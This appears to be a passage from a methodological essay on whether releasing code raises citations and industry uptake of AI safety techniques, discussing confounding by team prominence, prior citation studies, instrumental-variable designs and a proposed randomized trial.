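Papers with code average two and a half times as many citations as papers without it, although releasing code has no effect on any paper's citations. The gap arises entirely because prominent teams, whose papers are cited more anyway, release code more often. It would disappear if papers were compared only with others from similarly prominent teams.

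The example works only if prominent teams release code far more often than little-known ones. If 60 prominent teams and 40 little-known teams released code, the averages would be 40 with code and 30 without, a much smaller gap than at the five conferences. Nobody has shown that the link is that strong among safety researchers, and Chu and colleagues found no significant link between prominence and the quality of the code. So prominence alone may not explain a twofold difference.

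The same arithmetic works with "effective" in place of "prominent", so a study that controlled perfectly for the authors' reputations could still attribute uptake to code release when the technique's effectiveness caused it.

*Twin Papers* (2022) gives a real example of such a mistake. In a simple comparison across four computer science conferences, having "learning" in the title appeared to increase a paper's impact, with an estimated effect of 0.132. But the word is more common at machine-learning conferences, whose papers tend to get more citations than those at theory conferences. When the comparison used pairs of similar papers, the estimate was −0.017, or practically zero.

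### Larger controls, smaller effects

The largest study with controls for authors found no citation benefit from sharing code. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) examined about 122,000 papers, mostly biomedical, and controlled for the authors' average h-index, the field, the publication date and several other factors. Posting a preprint was associated with about 20% more citations and putting data in a repository with about 4% more, but sharing code had no significant association with citations. In the full model, the two estimates that apply to code shared online nearly cancel, leaving a difference of about −1% in citations.

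The result may not carry over to machine learning. Colavizza and colleagues suggest that people outside computer science may cite the code instead of the paper. However, they also found no significant effect when they analysed each field separately, including information and computing sciences, which had about 7,700 papers.

Other results are mixed. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, cites work by Goyal and colleagues that matched similar papers and estimated a gain of about 20% after a GitHub repository was created. Greater openness brought no reliable gain at the conference itself once the analysis excluded a few unusually popular papers on Portuguese. *Code sharing in ecology and evolution increases citation rates but remains uncommon* found that papers with code gathered citations faster, but its model also linked code to a lower citation count.

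Releasing code may well bring machine learning papers some extra citations, but the doubling at the five conferences is a poor estimate of how many. Goyal's estimate of 20% is more plausible because it comes from comparing similar papers.

### Effectiveness and company use are missing

None of these datasets includes an independent measure of how well each technique works under realistic conditions. To test the packaging explanation, researchers would need to compare equally effective methods that differ only in packaging, and they can't identify such methods without this measure. They also can't check whether effective methods spread without code. Papers' own scores are a poor substitute because they can come from lenient tests, as they did in model editing.

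The datasets also don't measure uptake by developers, so even a perfect estimate of how code affects citations would be little help in determining which techniques companies use on their models.

### Using rules and release dates as experiments

A change in publishing rules can help separate the effect of sharing from the effect of prominence, because it makes many authors share their work whether or not they are prominent. In *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations*, Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues (2019) examined 17 journals that began to require data sharing. Citations were about the same just before and just after the change. But some journals may not have enforced the rule, so the team then focused on two that did, one in economics and one in political science. In those two, the share of articles with data rose from less than a quarter to about 70%.

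To estimate how much sharing data raises a single article's citations, they used the rule as what economists call an instrument. Suppose a rule raises the share of articles with data from 25% to 70%, and average citations rise from 40 to 49. If the rule affects citations only by making authors share data, the average gain of 9 citations comes entirely from the 45% of articles that shared data because of the rule. Those articles gained an average of 9/0.45, or 20, citations each.

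Christensen and colleagues estimated a gain of 97 citations per article, with a margin of error of roughly 67. The gain did not appear in the first five years after publication, which suggests that studies of recent AI papers could miss a benefit that takes years to appear.

Zhou and colleagues found that the share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from 49% in 2018 to 70% in 2019, when the conference began a programme to encourage reproducible research. This rise could be used to test whether releasing code increases citations. But the programme also gave authors a checklist of details to report, and clearer papers might attract more citations even without code.

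Researchers could also follow papers whose code was released at different times after publication, and compare each paper's monthly citations before and after the release with those of similar papers still without code. Each paper would serve partly as its own control, so a famous author would matter less. Colavizza and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which monthly citations rose after repositories became public. But authors choose their release dates, and may release code just as a conference or a company's blog post brings attention to the paper. The before-and-after comparison for attribution graphs had a similar weakness, because a web interface opened on the same day as the library.

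### A trial with randomly assigned help

Random assignment would deal with this problem. Toolkits such as EasyEdit and OpenUnlearning add new methods over time, so their maintainers could choose at random which to add first. Researchers could then compare the methods already added with those not yet added. This would take little extra work, since the maintainers plan to add the methods anyway.

A fuller trial would also vary whether evidence about each technique is public. An independent team would first test several hundred safety techniques under the same realistic conditions. A random half would get an engineer's help with code, documentation and installation, while the rest would wait a year or two for it. Separately, the team would publish a random selection of the test results immediately and hold back the others for the same period. The results would differ depending on which of the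 two explanations is right.

| | If packaging drives uptake | If demonstrated effectiveness drives uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a strong method | Use rises | Little change |
| Help with a weak method | Use rises about as much | Little change |
| Good test results published | Little change | Use rises |
| Poor test results published | Little change | Use falls |

If both matter, help might increase use mainly for methods whose good results are already public. The trial would need an exception for dangerous failures, since it would be wrong to hide for a year that a filter people are using doesn't work.

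If citations vary as much as they do in Colavizza and colleagues' data after their controls, the trial would need about 280 techniques in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% gain in citations. That is about 560 techniques in total, more than the 413 papers Chu and colleagues collected. If packaging doubled citations, about 20 in each group would be enough. Citations in machine learning may vary more, which would raise both group sizes.

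The main outcome should be use of the techniques rather than citations. The team could count outside studies that ran each technique and ask the researchers whether they had installed the code, rewritten it themselves or had an AI agent rebuild it. Measuring uptake by developers would require the companies' help. Each company could report confidentially which techniques it had tried, which it had kept and why it had dropped the others, and an industry body could publish the totals. Although there are too few large developers to divide into groups, even a handful could provide useful answers because the trial would assign help to techniques instead of companies.
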